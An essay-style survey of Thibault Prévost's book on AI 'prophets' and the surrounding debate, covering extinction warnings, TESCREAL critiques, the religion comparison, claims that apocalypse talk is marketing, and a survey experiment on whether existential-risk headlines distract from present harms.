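# Thibault Prévost's "Les prophètes de l'IA" and the French debate on AI prophecy

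## The book, its author and the AI warnings of 2023

*Les prophètes de l'IA* ("The Prophets of AI") is an essay by the French technology journalist Thibault Prévost on the people who predict that artificial intelligence will destroy or save humanity. Its subtitle, *Pourquoi la Silicon Valley nous vend l'apocalypse*, means "why Silicon Valley sells us the apocalypse". Lux Éditeur, a Montreal house that publishes mostly history and left-wing political thought, published the book on 3 October 2024 in its series "Futur proche" ("near future").

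"Les prophètes de l'IA" is a short book for general readers. Lux gives its length as 216 pages, while a Swiss library record gives 207 and lists the book under two subject headings, artificial intelligence and the end of the world. A Canadian trade listing prices the paperback at $24.95. The blurb requires no knowledge of the field and translates the English word "doomers" as "les catastrophistes".

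### The author

Prévost is a freelancer who specialises in new technologies. He had worked for French media for about ten years when the book came out, and Lux names only one outlet in its note on him, Arrêt sur images. It began in 1995 as a television programme that critiqued the week's broadcasts and is now an ad-free subscription website with the motto "La critique média, en toute indépendance" ("media criticism, in full independence"). Prévost's column there is called "Clic gauche" ("left click"), a pun on the mouse button and his left-wing politics. He has continued to write about the subject since the book. In *L'IA va tous nous tuer* ("AI will kill us all"), Prévost (2026) criticised the press for yet another week of panic about AI.

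Prévost is a media critic, so he asks how a statement affects its audience and who gains when newspapers repeat it, as well as whether it is true. His book applies these questions to AI prophecy, meaning confident public predictions that AI will bring doom or salvation. One example is the essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about AI since the 2000s, published in *Time* in March 2023. Yudkowsky wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

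Prévost also belongs to the French tradition of technocritique, the political criticism of technology. Its writers deny that machines are neutral tools and ask who decides on them and who bears the burden. The sociologist Jacques Ellul, who published *La technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* in 1954, is a founding figure. In *Tout le monde déteste l'algorithme* ("Everyone hates the algorithm"), Prévost (2026) urges the French left to take up the "enjeu technocritique" (technocritical issue) before the next presidential election.

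### From ChatGPT to the open letter

The San Francisco company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By early February 2023 it had more than 100 million users, and no consumer application had ever grown so fast. Google announced a rival, Bard, on 6 February. On 14 March OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, and Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, introduced its assistant Claude.

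About a week later, on 22 March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute is an American nonprofit, founded in 2014, that works mainly on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future, for example under a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. The letter called on "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly.

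The letter gave mixed reasons for a pause, from propaganda and the automation of jobs to human obsolescence and a society-wide loss of control. More than 30,000 people signed, including the prominent AI academics Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Elon Musk. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and no laboratory paused. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short.

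### The one-sentence statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit then about a year old, published a one-sentence statement declaring that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

This time the company heads signed: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. More than 100 professors of AI also signed. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were among the first names on the list. Both hold the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and they are the two most cited computer scientists. Hinton had left Google earlier that month to speak freely about the dangers.

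Anyone who ran a laboratory and signed the March letter would have had to stop a training run. The May sentence asks nothing of anyone in particular, so Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could sign it and go on building. Several newspapers raised the suspicion of public relations almost at once, and Prévost made the charge of marketing a main claim of his book.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but thought the fear was misplaced. He argued that a superintelligent machine would have no built-in desire to preserve itself.

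Much of this argument depends on two terms for machines that did not exist in 2023. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most mental work. OpenAI had made AGI the company's purpose, and its 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people, such as a system better than the best scientists in every science. Both the extinction scenarios and the grandest promises mostly concern superintelligence.

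### Andreessen and the opposite camp

Marc Andreessen, who had helped write one of the first popular web browsers, replied on 16 October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He published it under his name alone on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm he runs, which has large holdings in technology companies. Much of the manifesto is a creed, with paragraph after paragraph opening with "We believe".

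He argues that AI can save lives, for example by finding treatments sooner, so slowing it down means more people die, and letting people die whom AI would have saved is "a form of murder". He then lists the ideas he considers enemies, starting with "existential risk" and including sustainability, technology ethics and the precautionary principle. His "patron saints" include economists, inventors and two pseudonymous accounts from a social media movement that calls itself "effective accelerationism".

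Accelerationism, in the AI debate, is the view that people should develop technology as fast as possible and that restraint does harm. Andreessen's murder argument is a pure example. "Booster" is a broader term for anyone who, like Altman, predicts that advanced AI will bring vast benefits and wants it built fast. In a February 2023 post on OpenAI's plans, Altman wrote that AGI could raise up humanity and give everyone remarkable new abilities, but also that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could do the world grievous harm. Three months later he signed the extinction statement, which placed him among both the boosters and those warning of AI's dangers in the same year.

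### Ideas from Oxford

The publisher's French blurb for *Les prophètes de l'IA* traces the prophets to Stanford, Harvard, MIT and Oxford, and includes philosophers among them. Oxford is relevant to a book about Silicon Valley because it was home to two bodies of thought that shaped the worry about extinction well before ChatGPT.

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It formed around Oxford philosophers at the end of the 2000s, focusing first on global poverty, and its donors became early funders of work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest foundation, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a small nonprofit. Longtermism is the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live in it. William MacAskill, one of the Oxford philosophers, argued for it to a general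 audience in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). On this view, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it also prevents all the lives that would have followed, so even a small chance of it matters a great deal. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group effective altruism and longtermism with five other currents under the name TESCREAL.

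### Who the "doomers" are

"Doomer" is a common and often mocking name for someone who thinks advanced AI may well destroy humanity. French writers have borrowed it untranslated and apply it broadly. Benoit (2026) sets out to decode the imagination of "doomers" in *IA : à qui profite la peur de la fin du monde ?* ("AI: who profits from the fear of the end of the world?"), an article on the independent news site Blast. The article starts from engineers who quit their jobs, bosses who ask for guardrails and billionaires who quote the Book of Revelation. The billionaires presumably include the investor Peter Thiel, who lectured on the Antichrist in San Francisco in 2025. Thiel fits the term poorly, because in those lectures he feared people who would halt technology in the name of safety.

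Even among people who do fear AI, the word spans very different positions:

- Company heads such as Altman and Amodei warn about the technology while they sell it. In 2023 they asked for rules, not for a stop; Altman proposed to the US Senate on 16 May an agency that would license the most powerful models.
- Some academics have no AI product to sell. Besides Hinton and Bengio there is David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, who founded the nonprofit Evitable to press for an "immediate indefinite international moratorium" on AI development.
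- Campaigners want a halt and organise for it. The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, the month of the extinction statement. The group wants no more powerful general systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control, and it proposes an international agency on the model of the one for nuclear energy.

Some people cross these lines. Connor Leahy founded the AI safety company Conjecture and ran it until 2026. He is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence.

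The people giving these warnings also can't be sorted by how worried they are. People in the field share estimates of "P(doom)", the probability they give to an AI catastrophe on the scale of civilisation or the species. Amodei said 10 to 25 percent in 2023. At the end of 2024, Hinton said 10 to 20 percent over thirty years. The figures are close, though the two men were not estimating quite the same event, yet Amodei runs a company that trains frontier models and Hinton has left the one he worked for. How worried each man is does not show what he stands to gain from being believed, and neither does the word "doomer".

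### The argument as the publisher presents it

In the blurb for *Les prophètes de l'IA*, Prévost writes that some call his subjects doomers and others call them techno-oligarchs, but "for the purposes of this book" he will call them the "prophets".

According to the book's blurb, AI start-ups in Silicon Valley, long a home to eccentric spiritualities, now sell investors the imminent end of time. In their story, AI becomes so intelligent as to be divine, able to save humanity or annihilate it. The blurb says the whole industry, which used to sell progress and the future, has taken on a religious tone and now sells metamorphosis and the end of history. It describes the people telling this story as mostly white men from elite universities and business, among them engineers, researchers, philosophers, investors and billionaires, and says at least one of them delivers an oracle in the press every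 week. In the blurb's account, these prophets want the public to believe they are all-powerful so that they can more easily impose their power, in a mixture of authoritarianism and "ultracapitalisme".

Lux wrote a different summary of Prévost's book for foreign publishers, beginning with 2023. According to Lux, the people who had developed the software, and grown richer from it, warned that it "could wipe us all out" and also asked for a halt to research. That account combines the March letter and the May statement. The executives who announced the danger in May had not asked for a moratorium in March. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and had left its board by 2018, comes closest to fitting both parts of the description. Lux then asks, "Extreme marketing or a real threat to humanity?" and answers that AI "cannot bring about the end of time", though it does seriously endanger civil society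 and people's freedoms.

The French blurb closes with nearly the same phrase as the English summary, but describes the prophets, rather than the tool, as a threat to civil society and freedoms. A reader could accept either claim without the other, since the owners of a harmless tool may still be dangerous.

The mixture of authoritarianism and capitalism now has a more popular name in France, technofascism, which spread after the book appeared. The term means an alliance between the power of technology companies and authoritarian politics, and the usual example is Musk, Thiel and Andreessen's support for Donald Trump. Ifri (2025), a French institute for international relations, described a spectacular rise of Silicon Valley's most radical figures with Trump's return to office. The introduction to *L'avenir du technofascisme* (Hadjadji and Tesquet, 2026), an interview with two journalists who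 use the word, traces the alliance to common enemies, such as democratic institutions and international law, rather than common principles. Others find the term too loose. *Du technofascisme au vectofascisme / From Technofascism to Vectofascism*, an essay on the website of the artist Grégory Chatonsky, treats the term's spread through the media and activist circles as a sign of conceptual weakness.

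According to Lux's two summaries, Prévost argues that people who predict AI will destroy humanity and people who predict it will save humanity are telling the same story, religious in tone, about a machine with godlike powers. He argues that this story brings money and authority to those who build and finance AI because it makes them seem all-powerful. In his view, AI will not end the world, but the power these people are gathering through it already endangers civil society and freedom.

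## The claim that doomers and boosters share one religion

Prévost was not the first in France to argue that people who fear AI and people who promise wonders from it believe the same thing. The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia did so in 2017. The blurb of his book *Le mythe de la singularité* runs the threat to humanity and the promise of a "transhumanité" together as one "nouveau millénarisme", a new version of the old belief that this world will soon end and a better one begin. Laid out as premises, the argument is:

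1. Both camps believe that a machine of near-divine power is coming soon.
2. Their ideas have common ancestors.
3. Their talk works as religion does, with prophets, an end time, salvation and an elect.
4. So people should study it as an ideology and not weigh it as a forecast.

Prévost's French blurb contains the first premise, in its description of AI as divine, and most of the third, in its references to "prophets" and their oracles. Lux's English summary of Prévost adds that the "techno-oligarchs" are "playing messiah". Neither summary contains the second premise, which is a reconstruction from English-language critics who make a similar case.

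The fourth is also a reconstruction, based on how he handles the news. In his September 2026 column, Prévost calls a warning from a "lanceur d'alerte" (whistleblower) of OpenAI and Anthropic a "prophétie apocalyptique", so he classifies the warning before anyone has examined it. But the claim in Lux's English summary that AI cannot end the world is also a forecast and needs evidence just as the opposite forecast does.

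### A machine like a god

Some people in the industry do talk about AI as a god. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the "singularity", the moment when machine intelligence overtakes ours and changes everything. He expects people to merge with AI and multiply their intelligence "a millionfold" by 2045. When an interviewer asked whether AI was his religion, he eventually said yes, according to Value the Markets' *AI Apocalypse?*. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, registered a church for the worship of an AI godhead.

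In this picture, God "is not found, but made", according to The Immanent Frame's *The future of the religious past* (2026). Atheists can believe this. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, the humanist chaplain Epstein recalls his teacher Sherwin Wine, an atheist rabbi who denied there was a God but "never said there wouldn't be one in the future".

Kurzweil is an easy case, though, and the premise is supposed to cover doomers as well as boosters. Yudkowsky expects a machine to outthink everyone and kill them, which is a belief about power and involves no worship. A 2024 *Guardian* article about him uses the phrase "God-level super-intelligence", but the words are the journalist's.

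Andreessen, one of the most prominent boosters, fits even less well. In a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he wrote that AI is code that people own and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also compared the movement worried about AI risk to an apocalyptic cult. He therefore denies the first premise and uses the third against his opponents.

Doomers and boosters both believe AI will soon be powerful enough to change nearly everything, but that belief need not be religious. Many people in 1945 thought the same about nuclear weapons without considering them divine.

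### The TESCREAL family tree

The fullest case for common ancestry is *The TESCREAL bundle*, a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday* by Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, and Émile Torres, a former longtermist. Besides effective altruism and longtermism, the acronym covers five currents:

- Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves, for instance with far longer lives or new senses.
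- Extropianism adds the settlement of space and the creation of "posthuman" minds very unlike ours.
- Singularitarianism is the expectation that people will build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Cosmism is close to extropianism.
- Rationalism, in this sense, is a community that Yudkowsky founded to help people reason and decide better.

Gebru and Torres argue that the wish to build AGI has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. They say the eugenicists' attitudes, including racism and contempt for disabled people, survive in the movement to build AGI. They also argue on engineering grounds, independent of this history, that nobody can properly test an undefined, do-everything system for safety, so researchers should build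 tools for defined tasks instead.

The religious part of the thesis is mostly Torres's. In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021), Torres attacked longtermism as a "secular religion" that serves the preferences of elites. In Population Balance's podcast episode *Highway to Hell*, Torres says transhumanism arose as an explicit replacement for traditional religion when Christianity was in decline, and offered much the same promises. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports Torres's view that doomers and accelerationists may be in a "clash of eschatologies", or rival doctrines about the end times, but belong to one futuristic faith.

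The claim of shared origins is accurate for some of the main figures. Yudkowsky was active on the extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, and he founded his institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence. He later came to think that doing so would probably kill everyone, and he now wants AI stopped. Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people in the field interested in AGI and had been important in the decision to start OpenAI, the company that did most to set off the AI race.

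Brennan accepts part of this in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism. Yudkowsky and Andreessen want opposite things, but Brennan thinks they can argue only because they agree that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon get very strange, that AI will do much to decide its course, and that minds descended from ours can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice at once that both parties believe in voting and in the right to criticise rulers, and would need the term "liberal democracy" to follow American politics at all.

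Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist may find the arguments about dangerous AI convincing and have no interest in posthuman minds. Even the philosopher Alice Crary's hostile history, *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, records that effective altruism's early causes included global poverty and animals in factory farms.

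Torres is also an awkward case for the label. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres, the leading critic of the bundle, is therefore much closer to Yudkowsky than Andreessen is on the question that matters most to legislators.

Brennan seems right about this. The term "liberal democracy" helps the peasant understand why Americans hold elections, but he can't use it to predict how anyone will vote on taxes. Likewise, "TESCREAL" doesn't help predict what someone wants done about AI. The family tree also leaves out people such as Hinton and Bengio, who came to the subject through decades of research on neural networks and became publicly alarmed in 2023, when the systems turned out to be more capable than they had expected. Anyone who includes them in the religion has to do so based on how they talk.

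### What makes someone a prophet

Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026) study that talk in *Prophetic memory*, a Cambridge University Press article that combines media studies, Old Testament scholarship and philosophy. They started with the AI figures who appeared most in the international press in 2023, then searched tweets, books, interviews and news reports from about 2016 to 2024 for texts that mention AI alongside words such as "apocalypse" and "end times". They read these texts passage by passage, as biblical scholars read scripture.

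They conclude that Altman, Musk, Yudkowsky, Hinton, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and others act like the Hebrew prophets by speaking in a time of crisis, claiming to see what is coming, and mixing doom with hope. When Harari warns that AI might extinguish "the light of consciousness itself", the scholars compare the line to Jeremiah, who looked to the heavens "and they had no light". They call the pattern "prophetic memory", a template that speakers and audiences carry without noticing and that gives the words their force.

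Lagerkvist and colleagues searched for AI together with "apocalypse", so they were bound to find apocalyptic talk, and they say they did not aim at a comprehensive survey. Their readings show that the resemblance exists, but not how common such talk is among people who work on AI. They also studied no audiences, so the claim about where the words get their force remains a conjecture. It is also hard for a speaker to avoid fitting the template. Harari denies being a prophet, and they answer that Amos did the same ("I am no prophet nor a prophet's son"). If both claiming and refusing the title count as evidence that a speaker fits, nothing he says about himself can count as evidence that he doesn't.

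Lagerkvist and colleagues differ from Prévost mainly over intention. In his account, the prophets pose as all-powerful on purpose. In the article, the prophets act "consciously or not", and the scholars hope to make them aware of the tradition they are repeating. The scholars think the industry builds power and revenue on prophecy, but a speaker can contribute to that without a plan. Their claim needs less proof than Prévost's because it doesn't depend on what Altman privately believes.

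Together, the two accounts define a prophet as someone with special authority who foresees a great transformation, warns of doom or promises salvation, and tells people how to act. Sam Altman fits this definition easily. In February 2022 he wrote that "we can cure all human diseases" and colonise space. In May 2023 he signed the statement on extinction, and at Davos in 2024 he said that OpenAI was nervous too but believed it could manage.

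Eliezer Yudkowsky fits nearly as well. He told the *Guardian* that humanity's remaining time looked "more like five years than 50 years", though he added that it could be two years or ten and that he was giving numbers only under pressure. He offers much less hope of salvation, because he thinks a superintelligence with the right goals would be wonderful but that nobody, himself included, knows how to make one.

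Yoshua Bengio, whom the article does not discuss, is harder to place. He has the authority, warns of catastrophe and tells governments what to do. In 2025 he also founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop a possible remedy, an AI that would check the behaviour of more dangerous ones. But his warnings are conditional. He argues that nobody can rule out a disaster if companies build superhuman agents without knowing how to control them, and he chairs an international scientific report that sets out the evidence and the experts' disagreements.

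Lagerkvist and colleagues' definition of a prophet is too wide, because it also fits the NASA climate scientist James Hansen. He told the US Senate in 1988 that he was 99 percent sure the warming was not a natural fluctuation, and he later published a book whose subtitle includes the words "the coming climate catastrophe and our last chance to save humanity". He had authority and foresight, and he warned of doom while offering a way out to those who listened. His authority came from science and not from God, but the definition still includes him because it counts the AI prophets' technical knowledge as "an external source" that stands in for the deity.

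One way to narrow the claim is to require that the same thing both threatens and saves. This excludes Hansen, who never suggested that carbon dioxide would save anyone, but still includes Altman. It also gets closer to what is odd about the AI case. However, it fits Yudkowsky only partly, and LawZero might be a reason to include Bengio again.

A better test is whether the audience has to take the speaker's word. Hansen published projections in 1988 that anyone could later compare with measured temperatures, and Bengio's report presents evidence that others can dispute. Yudkowsky publishes his reasoning at great length and invites criticism, but he also holds that the decisive experiment happens only once and leaves no survivors to learn from it. Altman's grandest promises have no dates, so nobody can show that they have failed.

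This test makes "prophet" a useful word, but the word no longer describes a camp, because it separates Bengio from Yudkowsky, who both fear extinction. Applying it also requires asking how well a prediction is supported, which people should not do according to the fourth premise.

### From likeness to dismissal

Thelot takes that last step explicitly in *The AI Apocalypse*. Because the prophesied end resembles all earlier ones, Thelot gives the warnings little weight in policy and values them chiefly as a sign of "repressed ancient anxieties".

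Logicians call this the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by where it came from. For example, Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe grew from a "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the Big Bang theory partly because it looked so much like Genesis. The resemblance was real, but measurements decided the question, above all the discovery in the 1960s of the faint radiation left over from the early universe.

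The origin of a belief can be evidence about whether to trust it. If someone would have predicted doom whatever the machines turned out to do, their prediction is no evidence about the machines. Every past prediction of the end of the world has also failed, which is a fair reason to start out sceptical. But this kind of argument can at most justify disregarding a person's testimony. It doesn't undermine the arguments and experiments, or support the claim that AI cannot end the world.

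Forecasts that sound prophetic can also be right. One of the sayings that Lagerkvist and colleagues analyse is Altman's remark in September 2022 that language models would soon bring the first serious challenge to Google in search. ChatGPT came out less than three months later. Altman also said that people were wrong to think such models would never add to scientific knowledge, and the models have since done so. The scholars note that in the Hebrew Bible, one mark of a false prophet was that his predictions failed.

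Another difficulty for the claim is that doomers and boosters want opposing policies. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite halt to AI research, under a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that broke it. Andreessen thinks that delaying AI kills people. *L'Antéchrist, c'est les autres* (Charlton, 2026) describes the lectures that Thiel, whose theology is explicit, has given from San Francisco to Rome, announcing an apocalypse in the form of a regulating world state. The treaty Yudkowsky wants is thus close to what Thiel calls the Antichrist.

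None of this refutes the comparison with religion, because people who share a religion have often fought over it. The political scientist Farrell, in *The Singularity is Nigh!*, compares the AI quarrel to a schism and traces its style back to Henri de Saint-Simon, who proposed two centuries ago to worship progress, with Isaac Newton as chief saint. But a government deciding whether to license AI models can't treat the two sides as interchangeable, because it has to judge which is closer to being right about AI.

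Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) is the closest English counterpart to Prévost's book. It also treats the singularity, the fear of rogue AI, effective altruism and the dream of space colonies as parts of one creed. Becker calls this creed an ideology of technological salvation, which reduces every problem to a technical one, suits the industry's profits and promises an escape from all limits, including death. Becker trained as an astrophysicist, though, and he spends much of the book on whether these futures could happen. He argues that Mars is a terrible place to live, that energy use can't grow forever, and that there is little reason to expect a machine to improve its own intelligence without limit. His doubts about AI may be mistaken, but they are about the forecast, so evidence can count for or against them.

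The ideology is still worth studying because two sides that share assumptions may both overlook whatever those assumptions leave out, and so never debate it. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a similar argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the Berlin nonprofit AlgorithmWatch. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but argue that the extreme positions, both optimistic and pessimistic, weaken AI governance. If the subject is always superintelligence, few people will ask who is accountable for the software that already decides on loans and welfare payments.

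Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of work on AI risk, said in 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk without a "runaway scenario". Current Affairs opens its attack on longtermism with this remark. Brennan replies that the disagreement is over facts. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand, and anyone who thinks AI is far more likely to cause extinction will worry more about AI.

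That is a fair point, but the estimate starts from a choice to measure risk by extinction. By that measure, a flood that drives a hundred million people from their homes barely counts. Andreessen, who lists sustainability among his enemies, disagrees with Tallinn about almost everything to do with AI, but each has a reason to give climate change a lower priority.

The extent of the omission varies considerably from person to person. Yudkowsky's essay in *Time* is almost entirely about extinction. Bengio signed the open letter of March 2023, which also covered propaganda and lost jobs.

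## The claim that the apocalypse is a sales pitch

In his subtitle, Prévost accuses Silicon Valley of selling the apocalypse, and "selling" covers several separate charges. Benoit makes three of them on Blast, arguing that a deliberately vague "existential risk" draws investors' money, lets the AI giants write the rules, and makes people forget damage already under way, such as the energy AI consumes and the jobs it threatens. Lux's English summary of Prévost adds that AI cannot bring about the end of time. A reader can accept any of these charges and reject the others, since a company can, for example, profit from a true warning.

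### What fear is worth to investors

A company that warns its product might overpower humanity is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. OpenAI gave a milder warning in February 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news. The model got wide press coverage as a result. OpenAI released the full version nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

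Anthropic did something similar in April 2026. It gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in hacking ability, and in June it launched a model of the same class for general use with added safeguards. The announcement was good advertising, but this time outsiders could check the warning, and a large part of it was accurate. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

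The blurb of Prévost's book presents the prophets' talk as a deliberate pitch. But a sincere belief that happens to be profitable would look much the same from outside, and Sam Altman's record fits that explanation at least as well. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, he had no model to sell, yet he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That June he told a conference that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that people would build great companies in the meantime.

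In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios (November 2026) reported that many employees of both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released, and that some insiders think training should stop. Employees who own shares would presumably lose money if training stopped. A sceptic can answer that the same report is good publicity for the companies, because it suggests they have models far more powerful than the ones they sell.

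People who talk this way can attract money without anyone lying. Those who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to start AI companies, and investors looking for an enormous return are more likely to fund them. *Au-delà de Thiel & Musk, comprendre le techno-fascisme comme processus structurel* (2025), a Points d'ancrage blog post that discusses Prévost's book from further left, takes this argument to its extreme. It treats Musk and Thiel as "avatars" of a capitalism that turns objects, relationships and thoughts into units a computer can process and a market can trade. That would explain the profit without assuming a plot, but it's so general that it would explain almost anything a technology billionaire did. Prévost doesn't allege a plot in his September 2026 column either. He says only that the latest media panic came "au plus grand plaisir de l'industrie" (to the industry's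 great delight).

Anthropic's stock market flotation is the largest case so far of investors paying for a company known for its warnings. On 19 November 2026 it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion. The price rose 17 percent on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, as the Associated Press (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Years of talk about catastrophe had clearly not frightened buyers away, but it is much harder to say whether it attracted them, because they were also buying a share in one of the world's strongest AI models.

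The day before, the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organised the 2023 extinction statement, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026). The signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists.

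In this case the warning was aimed at the seller, just before the sale. It's hard to call that marketing, unless every mention of danger counts as marketing, whoever makes it and however much it hurts the company. But the statement repeats part of Prévost's complaint, that a company is making money from a danger it describes. Unlike Prévost, it treats the danger as real, which makes the company's conduct worse.

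### Who writes the rules

Economists have a standard explanation for why a company might ask for regulation of its own industry. Complying with a rule often costs about the same whatever the size of the firm, so a licence that is a nuisance to OpenAI could put a start-up out of business. Many people read Altman's 2023 proposal for a licensing agency this way.

Marc Andreessen, a leading AI booster, makes a version of this claim in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrows an image from American Prohibition, when Baptists supported the ban on alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers supported it because it was good for business. AI has both, he writes, and its bootleggers are executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from competitors. Andreessen and his left-wing critics therefore agree about the motive, but he concludes that governments should leave AI companies alone,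 which Prévost opposes.

The companies' lobbying doesn't fit this account neatly, because they have often asked for less regulation. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the EU's AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill, later vetoed by the governor, that would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophic harm. A company that wanted to use fear to bring about strict rules that shut out its rivals would have welcomed that bill.

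The draft law that Anthropic circulated in the US Congress is better evidence that a company can use the subject to shape its own regulation. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the people who evaluate models would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

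Prévost could use the court test to support his argument. A company can agree that AI may cause a catastrophe, get the word written into a law, and then face very few limits, because hardly anyone could prove to a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. A hiring program that turns down qualified applicants would fall far short of the threshold.

But the people who called the bill too weak were safety advocates, who preferred the main bill already before Congress. They could argue that if the danger is as great as Anthropic says, a law that lets the government act only at the last moment is inadequate. *Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), an article in NVO, the magazine of the French trade union CGT, argues that belief in extinction lets the technology giants steer democratic debate and influence regulation. The October episode supports the claim about influencing regulation,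 but it also suggests that the companies can't control how the argument is used once other people take the belief seriously.

### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

Of the four charges, only distraction has been tested in a large experiment. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments conducted with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

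Three groups of participants read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. For consistency, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great the impact would be. If existential warnings distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms lower.

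| Effect of existential headlines on ratings of | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale 1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks an effect that remained statistically significant after correction for the many hypotheses tested, and a dash means the article gives no figure. The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing existential harm. They didn't reliably lower concern about immediate harm, and in the first experiment they raised it slightly. Only the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment suggests that the headlines distracted people from immediate harm, but it just missed significance after correction (p =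 0.051) and disappeared in the larger third experiment. In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the rationalists' forum *LessWrong*, goes further than the data in concluding that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

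Her caution is right. A survey respondent can rate both extinction and bias as serious concerns, but a newspaper has only one front page and a parliamentary committee has limited time. The experiments also measured answers soon after a single reading, whereas Prévost is writing about years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, notes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

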